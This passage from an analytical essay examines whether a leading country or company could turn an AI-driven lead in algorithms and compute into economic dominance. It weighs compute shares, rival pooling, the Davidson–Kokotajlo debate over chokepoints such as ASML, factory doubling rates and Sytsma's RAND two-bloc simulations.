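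The example rests on three simplifying assumptions. First, it holds each side's share of compute fixed, although total compute can grow. If the leader had 40 percent of the compute instead of 25, it would need only a 2.3-fold lead at *r* = 2 and an 11-fold lead at *r* = 1.2. With half or more, it would need no lead at all. The United States may be in that position now, with about 75 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI counted, but it depends on Taiwanese factories for new chips. If American capacity stopped growing after a break while the others doubled theirs every year, the others would catch up in about 19 months and have three times as much after a little over three years. The United States would have to build up the lead shown in the table in that time.

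Perfect pooling is the most favourable assumption for the rivals. Companies guard their methods, and governments outside the leader's bloc may distrust one another as much as they distrust the leader. If the rivals split into three equal blocs that shared nothing, each would have as much compute as the leader, and any lead would be enough to stay ahead whenever *r* is above 1. If they pooled so badly that their 75 percent of compute was only as effective as 50 percent, the required lead would be 4-fold at *r* = 2 and 64-fold at *r* = 1.2. A leader could therefore gain as much by keeping its rivals apart as by improving its own algorithms, but cutting off trade with all of them at once would give them a reason to cooperate.

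Finally, the example assumes that rivals can't copy the leader's improvements. If they could copy each one after six months, a leader progressing at the recent pace would never be more than twofold ahead.

The equation leaves out other limits, and they don't all favour the same side. A ceiling on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once would make the rivals' extra compute less valuable, so the leader would need a smaller lead. A shortage of compute for experiments would favour the rivals, because better algorithms would add AI researchers faster than the leader could test their ideas.

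### From better AI to a larger economy

A leader that won the race in algorithms would still have to turn its lead into factories before others caught up in AI. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed most about this step. Davidson pointed out that the companies that own essential machines could hold out for a large share of the profits. If the leader offered poor terms, ASML, for example, could wait six months and work with whoever was second. If the leader tried to do without ASML, the second-placed country could team up with ASML and recover some lost ground. Foreign governments could also tax anything the leader's companies produced on their soil.

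Kokotajlo replied that a leader with far superior AI would find a way round one uncooperative company. It could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to build machines for the leader instead. He also thought ASML was close to the most extreme monopoly anyone could name, and that owners of robots, ordinary factories and raw materials would find it much harder to act together. Davidson agreed that ASML was among the hardest cases but thought going to its suppliers would still take many months, because ASML had built up its factories from years of their output. Much of its knowledge is on computers with no internet connection and in the heads of its staff.

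The outcome would depend largely on how fast factories can multiply. Davidson came to think that the most plausible route for a single company was to have a lead of about six months and $250 billion of its own machines and robots, which could double in number every month at first and then faster. At a steady doubling every month, $250 billion becomes $16 trillion in six months, which is only 4 percent of the world's $400 trillion of capital. The company would need more than ten doublings to match the world. Davidson still bet against it, though he found it more plausible than when he wrote the essay. A country that already had a quarter of the world's capital would start much closer to matching the world.

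Simulations suggest a slower divergence. In the RAND model of two blocs, Sytsma measured how long the leader took to reach 100 times the follower's income, in the runs where it did. The median was about 10 years when AI sped up its own improvement, though some runs took only three. It was about 14.5 years when the leader got there by reinvesting its income. The leader would outgrow the follower sooner, since a majority requires a far smaller gap. Still, the follower would usually have years to react, and Sytsma found that weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late.

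Sytsma's model has only two blocs, a leader and a follower, so it leaves out companies and countries that could choose between them. In Davidson's reply to Kokotajlo, that choice gave ASML its bargaining power. If most such countries sided with the leader, it would have the larger bloc and little reason to isolate itself. If they sided with the follower, the leader would have to do without their machines and compete with a rival that had them.
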